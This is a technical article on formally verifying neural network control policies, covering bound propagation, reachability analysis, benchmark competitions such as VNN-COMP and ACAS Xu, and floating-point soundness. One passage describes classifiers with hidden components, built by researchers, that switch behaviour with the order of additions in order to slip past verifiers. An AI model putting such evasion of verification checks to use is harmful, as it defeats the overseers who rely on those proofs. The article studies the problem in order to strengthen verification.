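# Formal verification of learned control policies when the environment changes

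## The closed loop and the form of a bounded guarantee

Formal verification of learned control policies, a field between control engineering and computer science, uses mathematical proof to establish that a physical or simulated system stays safe while a neural network controls it. The network might set the acceleration of a car, fire the thrusters of a spacecraft or balance a pendulum. Unlike a test drive, a proof covers every case inside a region specified beforehand, including cases nobody thought to try. However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the car and the road, and the actual car and road may differ from it. Much of the research is about how to allow for that difference in advance and how to detect it once the system is running.

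### Policy, plant and loop

The neural network is the *policy*, which engineers also call the controller. At each step it receives an *observation*, a list of numbers such as speeds and distances, and computes an *action*, such as an acceleration command. The action changes the state of the *plant*, the system under control, which engineers describe by equations of motion. The new state produces a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The policy and plant together form the *closed loop*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the action. They then replace u(t) with the policy's output, π(x(t)), which gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), a single function from each state to the next.

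A proof also needs assumptions about everything outside the policy: the equations of motion, the sensors, other road users, the timing of the control steps, disturbances, and the system's possible starting states. Together, these assumptions form the *environment model*.

Most learned policies are trained in one of two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the network acts in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to raise a numerical reward. In *imitation learning*, the network learns to reproduce the actions of a competent controller, either a person or another program. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), an account of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, describes benchmarks of both kinds. One is a spacecraft-docking policy trained by reinforcement learning. Another is a policy for a simple wheeled vehicle that imitates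 a model predictive controller, a conventional program that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step.

Neither kind of training provides a guarantee. A policy with a high average reward can still fail badly in rare situations, and a copy of a safe controller may be unsafe where it differs from the original. Checking the network's decisions one at a time is not enough either. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still break a safety rule, because small errors add up over a long run. The policy's actions also determine which states it encounters next.

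### A running example

A very small closed loop is enough to show most of what follows. Its state x is a single number, which one can picture as the sideways distance of a vehicle from the middle of its lane. At step k it changes according to

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) + w(k),

where u is the action and w a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The policy is a network with two neurons,

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

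where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For positive x only the first neuron is active, and for negative x only the second. In both cases the output is −x. The closed loop is therefore x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k). Nobody would train a network to compute −x, but a reader can check every claim about this one by hand.

Starting states lie in [−1, 1]. The system is safe as long as |x| is at most 1.2, and the question is whether it stays safe for 5 steps. In the nominal model w = 0, so the state halves at every step. The nominal system therefore stays safe, with |x| never above 1 and at most 1/32 after 5 steps.

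### The guarantee as a conditional statement

Written out in general, the guarantee has this form:

for every starting state x(0) in X0, every environment in E, and every step k from 0 to T, the state x(k) lies outside U.

Here X0 is the set of starting states, E the set of environments that the proof allows for, T the horizon and U the set of unsafe states. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give a definition of this kind, in which E contains the admissible perturbations to the motion and a new perturbation may occur at every step. They call it the avoid property and let the unsafe set change with time, which is necessary if the obstacle is another vehicle. They pair it with a reach property, which requires every run to reach a goal set as well. The statement contains no probabilities, so a single failure from one starting state in one admissible environment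 makes it false.

A bounded guarantee is a conditional statement that if the system starts in X0 and the environment belongs to E, then the system avoids U up to time T. The input region X0, the horizon T and the disturbances in E limit what the statement covers, and loosening any of these three bounds makes it harder to prove, or false. Suppose that in the running example w may take any value between −0.7 and 0.7. From x = 1, the worst disturbance takes the state to 1.2, which is just allowed, and then to 1.3, which is not. The guarantee now holds for a horizon of one step and fails for two. With a smaller starting region, [−0.6, 0.6], the worst run goes through 1.0 and 1.2 before it reaches 1.3, so the guarantee holds for two steps and fails at the third. A claim that a policy "is verified" therefore has no definite meaning unless all three bounds are specified.

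An interval bound on disturbances is not enough to define E, which also depends on whether the disturbances can change over time. The wheeled-vehicle benchmark in the competition has an error term between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach, one of the tools, treats this error as an unknown constant. This covers a smaller set of environments than allowing the error to vary over time within the same interval.

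An *environment shift* is any difference between the environment model and the deployment environment. The proof remains correct after a shift, but the system may no longer be safe. If the wind in the running example blows steadily at w = 0.7, the proof for w = 0 is still correct, but a vehicle that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe region at the second step.

### A cruise-control benchmark

The cruise-control problem in the same competition has all these parts at a more realistic size. A car with a neural network controller follows a lead car, which suddenly brakes. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. It observes the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The cars may start anywhere in these ranges, in metres and seconds:

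| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration command | −2 throughout | output of the network |

The safety rule requires the distance between the cars to be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. At 30 metres per second, the minimum is 52 metres. The rule must hold for 5 seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that it does, taking between about 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. One of them, immrax, modelled the network as reacting continuously rather than every 0.1 seconds, so its proof is for a slightly different closed loop.

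The proof allows for uncertainty only in the starting states. The set E contains exactly one environment, in which the lead car's command is −2 and the equations of motion are exact, so the theorem does not cover a lead car that brakes harder. The 5-second horizon also makes the rule easy to satisfy. If the cars start in the worst corner of the starting region, 79 metres apart, and the following car simply holds its speed of 30.2, the benchmark's equations still give a gap of about 67 metres after 5 seconds, some 15 more than the rule requires. The same car would break the rule within 7 seconds. A policy that ignored the braking car altogether would therefore pass the benchmark, but the benchmark is still a fair exercise for the tools, since they must follow the network through 50 decisions.

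### Sound, complete and undecided

A verifier is *sound* if every property that it declares true is true. It is *complete* if it can also settle every property, given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives nearly the same definitions and treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification algorithms from a safety perspective. In practice a verifier can return three answers, which are "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" in the software that Li and colleagues present. A falsified property should come with a *counterexample*, which is a specific starting state, and where relevant a specific disturbance, that leads the system to an unsafe state.

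The third answer exists because most tools compute an *over-approximation* of the set of states that the closed loop can reach, rather than the exact set. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and may contain others. If it contains no unsafe states, the closed loop cannot reach one, and the verdict "verified" is sound. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the closed loop may never reach any of them.

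This happens at the first step of the running example. A crude method analyzes the policy alone and finds that for x in [−1, 1] the action u also lies in [−1, 1]. It then adds half the action interval to the state interval and concludes that the next state lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. That crosses the limit of 1.2, so the answer is "unknown", although the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The bound is loose because the method does not use the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. Splitting the starting region at zero and treating each half separately recovers part of this information. For x in [0, 1], the action lies in [−1, 0] and the next state in [−0.5, 1]. By symmetry, the other half gives [−1, 0.5]. Both results lie inside the starting region [−1, 1], so the same argument applies at each later step, and the system is safe for all 5 steps.

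An "unknown" result thus depends on the tool as much as on the policy. On the competition's quadrotor benchmark, JuliaReach could not prove that the aircraft settles at its target altitude from starting positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero, although simulations suggested that it does. It succeeded only after its developers shrank each of those ranges a hundredfold. CORA, another of the four tools, proved the property for the original ranges in 33 seconds.

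Soundness is a property of the algorithm, and the software that implements it can still have bugs and rounding errors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sister competition for tools that verify networks without a plant. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Eight of the 13 tools nonetheless had at least one entry in the table of incorrect results. The winner had one, the tool in fourth place had 94, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they overstate how often a tool declared a false property proved. Still, they are a reason to check any important proof with a second tool.

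A reported violation is easier to check than a verdict of "verified". Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, as the organisers do. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation. A "verified" verdict can't be checked this way, and Ladner and colleagues name requiring tools to supply a proof with each one as a longer-term goal.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

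Running the closed loop many times takes little computation, needs fewer assumptions than verification and often finds real faults. The systematic search for a failing run is called *falsification*. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it differs from verification only by a negation. Falsification is easier because the search need not be exhaustive, but for the same reason, finding no failing run does not guarantee that none exists.

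A modified version of the running example shows the size of the gap. Three more neurons can add a narrow spike to the policy's output, so that the state jumps out of the safe region only from starting states in an interval 0.001 wide near x = 0.9. A random start in [−1, 1] hits that interval with probability 0.0005, so a thousand random runs would all miss it about 61 per cent of the time. Ten thousand runs would very probably find it, but only because the example has one dimension. With six uncertain quantities, as in the quadrotor benchmark, a box that takes up the same fraction of each range fills about 10⁻²⁰ of the starting region, and no feasible number of random runs will hit it.

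Testing supports a statistical claim. A thousand independent runs without a failure justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided that the initial states in deployment follow the same distribution as those in the test. That is good enough for many purposes, but no number of successful runs can prove that the policy succeeds from every state in a region.

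Trained policies do have faults of this sort. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a network that drives behind another car on a highway and can brake, coast or accelerate. They then checked it against a formal model in which the car ahead may brake at full force at any moment. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose an action that the model could not certify as safe. Such an action need not end in a crash, since that also depends on what the other car does next. But the researchers observed 538 crashes when they replayed the cases in the simulator's default version, where they had trained the network.

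## Properties of the policy network over a region of inputs

The simplest properties of a policy leave the plant out altogether. Take a region X of inputs, for example every observation a car might receive while it is too close to the vehicle ahead, and a set Y of outputs that would be wrong there, such as any command to accelerate. The *one-step property* is

for every x in X, the output π(x) lies outside Y.

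Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot whose network scores three actions (forward, left and right) from laser range measurements and the direction of the goal. For an obstacle directly ahead, X is a small box around the corresponding measurements, which allows for sensor noise, and Y contains every output in which "forward" scores highest. The property involves no equations of motion, so a general-purpose neural network verifier can check it.

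A verifier can search the input region X for an input whose output lies in the forbidden set Y, or it can compute an over-approximation of the network's outputs on X and compare that with Y. If the over-approximation does not intersect Y, the property holds. If it partly overlaps Y, the result is inconclusive. If it lies entirely inside Y, every input in X violates the property.

In the running example, the size of the control action is |u| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Let X be [−1, 1], and suppose the motor cannot deliver more than 1.5, so Y is the set of numbers above 1.5. The sum equals |x|, which never exceeds 1 on X, so the property holds. Whether a verifier can prove it depends on how it computes its bounds.

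### Interval propagation and linear bounds

Interval propagation computes the range of values each neuron can take, one layer at a time. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom, and smallest in the opposite case. ReLU then turns a range [a, b] into [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)]. In the example, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU output ranges over [0, 1] and their sum over [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the result is "unknown". The sum can't actually reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval propagation doesn't account for the two neurons sharing an input.

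Linear bound propagation does keep such a record. The best-known version, CROWN, dates from 2018. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z ranges over [a, b], with a negative and b positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. If a and b have the same sign, the neuron is *stable* and needs no approximation, because ReLU(z) equals z over the whole range when both are positive and 0 when both are negative.

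To find an upper bound on an output, the method writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with its upper line where the weight is positive and its lower line where the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is at one of the corners. The same procedure, applied to the layers before each inner neuron, gives that neuron's range [a, b].

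The upper lines for the size of the action are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which sum to 1 because x cancels. The lower lines, αx and −αx, sum to 0 if both neurons have the same slope. The size therefore lies in [0, 1], which proves the limit of 1.5.

The optimised form of the method, α-CROWN, also searches for good values of α. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the program can adjust the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any point without losing soundness. The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. The action, u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has the upper bound −αx + (1 − x)/2, which is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1 + α. The best choice is therefore α = 0, which gives the exact maximum of 1. For the next state, x + 0.5u, the same lines give the upper bound 0.25 + (0.75 − α/2)x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. The best choice here is α = 1,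 which gives the exact maximum of 0.5. Interval propagation, as the previous section showed, gives 1.5 for the next state and can't rule out an unsafe state.

### Exact solving and why it is hard

Linear bounds can be too loose, however well the program chooses the slopes. Exact methods instead consider the two cases of each ReLU, which outputs z when z is at least 0 and outputs 0 when z is negative. Once every neuron has a case, the whole network is linear. If linear inequalities describe X and Y, a linear program can then decide whether any input in X leads to an output in Y for that combination of cases. This becomes difficult with many unstable neurons, because n of them have 2ⁿ combinations.

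A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula made of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, searches these combinations of choices without listing them all. When a few choices contradict each other, it discards every combination that contains them. NeuralSAT, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, also records each contradiction to avoid repeating it.

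*Mixed-integer programming* represents the two cases by a variable d that must be 0 or 1. The equation y = ReLU(z), for z in [a, b], becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − a(1 − d), y ≤ bd.

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and d = 0 forces y = 0. If d may also take values in between, the highest y that the constraints allow is b(z − a)/(b − a), which is CROWN's upper line. A mixed-integer solver starts from a similar approximation and makes it exact by fixing the values of d. Tight ranges [a, b] shorten this work considerably, so the competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes optimised linear bounds before it passes a small network to a mixed-integer solver.

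Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would solve them all. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The neuron ReLU(r − p − q) is then 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Two more neurons per variable rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, because ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities 0, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

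The problem is no harder than that either. If someone supplies the right case for every neuron, a single linear program finds the counterexample.

This construction needs only one hidden layer, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, tests them on networks of this kind, using 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles whose answers the organisers know. However, NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a trained policy may not resemble a logic puzzle.

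### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers combine bounds that are quick to compute with splitting the problem into cases. *Branch and bound* first computes bounds for the whole problem. If these do not settle whether the property holds, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by fixing one neuron to a different case in each part, and bounds each part separately. It continues until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample.

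The previous section described a policy with a narrow spike near x = 0.9, which a thousand random runs would probably miss. Three extra neurons produce such a spike if one adds this term to the action:

3000 × [ReLU(x − 0.899) − 2ReLU(x − 0.9) + ReLU(x − 0.901)].

The term is 0 outside [0.899, 0.901] and reaches 3 at x = 0.9, where the action becomes −0.9 + 3 = 2.1, so the property u ≤ 1.5 is false. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of about 600. Optimised linear bounds reduce this only to about 570, because the factor of 3000 multiplies the small gaps between each ReLU and the lines that bound it.

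Splitting on the middle neuron gives one part with x ≤ 0.9 and another with x ≥ 0.9. Two of the three spike neurons become stable in each part, and the optimised linear bound falls to 2.1 in both. The bounds peak at x = 0.9. Running the network on that input gives an action of 2.1, so a single split is enough to find a counterexample.

Real networks may need very many splits, and in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially. Tools differ in what they split. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, cuts the input region for small networks and fixes neuron cases in larger ones. α,β-CROWN uses the fixed cases when computing its linear bounds, so most of the computation can run on a graphics processor. How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network represents its function. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have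 fewer stable neurons while computing the same function. The same property then takes longer to check.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. An early prototype stored its advice in a very large lookup table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

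Katz and colleagues formulated ten one-step properties of these networks. One requires that the network not output "clear of conflict", the advisory that calls for no turn, when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method of linear programming and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. In 2017 it could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

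Those checks are now routine. The competition applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 in 2026, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

These properties do not establish that the aircraft stay apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters that end in a collision. Allowing the intruder to turn would not remove those encounters, since it could still fly straight.

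The 2017 proofs remain correct despite this finding. The ten properties restrict the advice only in selected situations, and a series of advisories can lead to a collision even if none of them violates a property. A proof of collision avoidance has to follow the states of both aircraft over time. The finding concerns networks that imitate an early prototype, not the operational system, but it is a clear case in which years of successful one-step verification left the main safety question open.

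### What the verifiers could settle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 checks from 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that its team had won four years in a row, and the team won again in 2025 and 2026. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months. Unlike α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck had no entry in the table of incorrect results.

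A few tools leave out one ingredient, so the results give some idea of how much each ingredient contributes. The table below lists properties that each tool proved. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while the image classifiers in the last column have 784 or 3,072.

| Tool | Method | ACAS Xu | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, with splitting | 139 | 25 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search | 139 | 24 |
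| Agate | Intervals, with input splitting | 85 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splitting | 54 | 21 |

With five inputs, crude intervals and many splits of the input region prove more than good linear bounds without splits, but with hundreds of inputs splitting achieves nothing and the quality of the bounds is decisive. The comparison is rough, because Agate is an unfinished program and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, it suggests that a policy with a handful of state variables is much easier to verify than one that works from camera images.

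Developers can sometimes convert a policy that takes images into one that takes only a few numbers. One benchmark in the competition uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark places an image-generating network in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. The property to check is that the network's output stays close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear controller. Nine tools settled all 60 checks. The proof covers only images that the generating network can produce, which may not include everything a camera would record.

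The tools' results differed much more on another control benchmark. It consists of 80 checks that a network-controlled quadrotor returns to equilibrium, with a small network used in place of the equations of motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved or disproved all 80, and no other tool proved any of the 68 that hold.

Larger networks remain difficult to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 checks of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. It failed to finish 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. From this pool he drew 60 checks for the competition, deliberately including many hard ones, and the best tool settled 38.

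High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a verification tool will suit a new application. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) studied centimetre-sized drones that glide on the wind like winged seeds and are meant to follow a set path. This system differed substantially from the competition benchmarks. Robust training improved the controllers, but the drone's complex motion and the limitations of the two tools used, Vehicle and CORA, kept the verified results small in scope.

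### The network that runs

All the methods above analyze a network that computes with real numbers. The network on board a vehicle computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the two networks are different mathematical objects and that a proof about the first does not necessarily hold for the second.

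The order of additions is enough to make a difference. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, the number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The computer therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, and adding from left to right gives

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

In real arithmetic both sums are 1. A neuron adds many terms, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs that the computer processes together. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from one run to the next.

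Careful verifiers already round their bounds outwards, so the bounds always contain the real-valued result. They also contain the floating-point result if the deployed network adds in the same order as the verifier. The paper proves that with other orders the bounds can miss the floating-point result, even when the function is a plain sum, and conjectures that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

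To test existing verifiers, researchers built image classifiers with a hidden component that reacts to the computing environment. Such a network classified 98 per cent of handwritten digits correctly in some environments and 0.1 per cent in others. Processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to switch one network between these two results. All ten verifier configurations tested detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest case, but missed it in the hardest case and in a network that reacted to numerical precision. In the hardest case, the hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, although some possible order of additions would have triggered it.

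An attacker who knows where the rounding happens designs these networks. They show that a proof in real arithmetic gives no protection against a malicious supplier. They are much weaker evidence about an ordinary trained policy, where rounding errors are normally tiny and matter only if an output is very close to the edge of Y.

Such close cases occur without any attacker. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the forbidden set by up to a millionth. Under the looser scoring, two tools swapped places in the ranking, and the number of incorrect results rose from 7 to 58, excluding those from SobolBox,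 whose "verified" answers are unsound by design. Under the 2026 rules, a tool receives full points for a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance, but rivals that declared the property proved are no longer penalised.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) proposes treating rounding as one more bounded disturbance. The verifier proves that π(x) + e lies outside Y for every error e of size at most δ, rather than proving this only for π(x). A separate tool then generates code for the network and proves that the code's total rounding error stays below δ. In the running example, the action never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.5, so the property holds for any error up to 0.5. If the limit were exactly 1, the property would still hold in real arithmetic, but it would not hold with any positive δ.

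A safety rule can also lack robustness before any network is involved. Teuber and colleagues describe a robot that can only stand still or drive towards a wall. The rule "never drive further than the remaining distance" is safe in exact arithmetic. But when the robot touches the wall, the only permitted speed is 0, and any error above 0 causes a collision. No controller can satisfy this rule robustly, however precise its arithmetic, unless the robot can also reverse. An earlier cruise-control rule, proved safe in differential dynamic logic (a formal language for systems that mix computation and motion), had a similar flaw because it relied on the car delivering its full braking power exactly. The researchers had to revise the rule before they could verify a network against it.

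With the revised rule, the method worked on a cruise-control network with 256 neurons and more than 12,000 parameters. Verification took about 9 minutes with an allowed error of 1.0 in the acceleration, compared with 2 minutes for the original real-valued property. Generating the code took another hour and a half. A second cruise-control network chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. Near a boundary between these choices, even a tiny error can change the decision, so the proof has to show that either decision is safe wherever a change is possible. The method also worked on two networks from a vertical collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. That system's full set of networks is unsafe even in exact arithmetic, so better rounding guarantees would not make it safe.

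This approach meets the objection when the developer controls the arithmetic. The generated code uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. Integer additions are exact as long as they do not overflow, so their order does not change the result. The guarantee does not cover a policy that runs in floating point through a standard machine-learning library.

The same idea could be extended to that case. A textbook result in numerical analysis bounds the rounding error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, by roughly n − 1 times the relative rounding error of one operation times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 256 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound in single precision is about 0.0015, which is small next to the margins in the cruise-control study. For the sum with 2⁵³, the bound is about 4, which covers the discrepancy of 1. A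 verifier that added this allowance at every neuron would not need to find the worst order, and it would return "unknown" instead of "verified" on a network with hidden terms of that size. It would still have to assume a particular number format. The allowances would also accumulate from layer to layer, so the approach is more promising for small policies than for large image networks.

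## Safety of the closed loop over a fixed time horizon

Because a series of individually acceptable actions can still end in a crash, a verifier has to follow the plant as well as the policy. The usual method is *reachability analysis*, which computes, for each moment up to the horizon, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. It begins with the region of starting states and repeats four operations:

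1. Enclose the policy's outputs over the current set of states.
2. Push the states, together with those outputs, through the plant's equations for one control period, and enclose the result.
3. Compare the result with the unsafe set. If they overlap, the answer is "unknown", unless a tighter computation removes the overlap.
4. Otherwise, make the result the current set and go back to the first operation, until the horizon.

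Li and colleagues call the resulting sequence of sets a forward reachable tube. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove by induction that the tube is sound. The first set contains every possible starting state, and if the current set contains every state the system can be in now, the next set contains every state it can be in one period later. The proof works for any enclosure, however loose.

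The same sets can prove that the system reaches a goal, provided that the final set lies entirely inside the goal region.

Most plants move continuously, but the policy issues a new command only at intervals, say every 0.1 seconds. A car could be clear of an obstacle at the start and end of an interval but hit it in between. Tools for continuous plants therefore enclose all the states that occur during the interval, not only those at its end. The running example uses discrete time, so one set per step is enough.

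### Keeping the action tied to the state

As the first section showed, plain intervals fail at the first step of the running example. They give [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state because they do not record which action belongs to which state. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) criticised earlier methods for this mistake, which amounts to applying both the largest and smallest control values at every state.

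Their remedy was to use linear bounds on the policy, which keep u as a function of x. With a lower slope of 0.5, each ReLU in the example lies between two parallel lines, and the action satisfies

−x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5.

Putting this into x + 0.5u gives a next state between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25. For x in [−1, 1], the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75], which is inside the limit. The true set of next states is [−0.5, 0.5]. As the previous section showed, a lower slope of 1 would give this set exactly. But a realistic network leaves some gap whatever the slopes, and the parallel lines will be useful below.

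If the current set is [−r, r], plain intervals give a next set of radius 1.5r, these linear bounds give 0.75r, and the true radius is 0.5r. Over five steps the radii are:

| Step | Plain intervals | Linear bounds, slope 0.5 | True set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.563 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.422 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 5.063 | 0.316 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 7.594 | 0.237 | 0.031 |

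With plain intervals, the computed sets keep growing, although the real system settles down. Linear bounds prove safety at every step, even though the last set they give is 7.6 times as wide as the true one. They succeed because the policy shrinks the set of states faster than the bounds inflate it. Each step halves the true width and the bounds inflate the result by a factor of 1.5, so the computed width is multiplied by 0.75. If the true width shrank by only a tenth at each step, the same looseness would make the computed set grow by 35 per cent a step. A policy that corrects errors slowly is therefore harder to verify than one that corrects them quickly, even if both are safe.

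### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

With more than one state variable, the shape of the set matters too. The simplest shape is a box, which has one interval per variable. Suppose the plant turns a square by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the square, and the next step turns that box instead of the square. After eight steps the square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this *wrapping error*. It affects any vehicle whose heading changes, and Akinwande and colleagues think it is probably why their box-based tool, CLIPPER, did worse than CORA on a wheeled vehicle and a navigating robot.

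A *zonotope* avoids the problem for linear plants. It is the set of all points

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ, with every aᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the *generators*. Turning a zonotope means turning its centre and generators, with no error at all, so the square in the example returns to its original size.

A zonotope also records how variables depend on each other, because they can share a factor aᵢ. In the running example, the starting state is x = a₁. The parallel linear bounds give the action as u = −a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.25a₃, where a₂ and a₃ stand for the unknown errors of the two neurons. The next state is then

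x + 0.5u = 0.5a₁ + 0.125a₂ + 0.125a₃,

which is at most 0.75, as before. The factor a₁ has partly cancelled, which could not happen if x and u were separate intervals. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, built their method around this bookkeeping, so that the dependencies survive as the set passes between network and plant. The price is that every unstable neuron adds a generator at every step. Tools keep the number manageable by merging generators, and this adds a little error of its own.

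Few plants are linear. The equations of a car or an aircraft contain sines, cosines and products, which can turn a zonotope into a set that is not a zonotope. A *Taylor model* represents each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. For example, when θ is between −0.5 and 0.5, sin θ equals θ − θ³/6 to within 0.0003. A *polynomial zonotope* allows products and powers of the factors aᵢ to multiply the generators, so the set can have curved edges. If the plant's equations are polynomials, they map a polynomial zonotope exactly to another polynomial zonotope.

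The tools in the yearly ARCH competition combine these shapes differently. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, a method that *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) introduced. CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but with linear bounds on the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and its own routines for the plant. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early tools, which passed network bounds to existing plant software or translated the network into a form it accepts, often had large over-approximation errors. How a tool combines the network and plant analyses still matters. In Akinwande and colleagues' comparison of six tools, the two that produced the tightest sets on most problems, CORA and CLIPPER, each use a single kind of abstraction throughout.

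Taylor polynomials can give very loose enclosures when the set is wide. They match a function at the centre of the set, and for many functions the series converges only up to a certain distance from there. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. The function never exceeds 1, but its Taylor series begins 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴, so at x = 1 every term is 25 times as large as the one before. The degree-10 Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times too wide, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree approximates the function over the whole interval, and its enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the function's true range.

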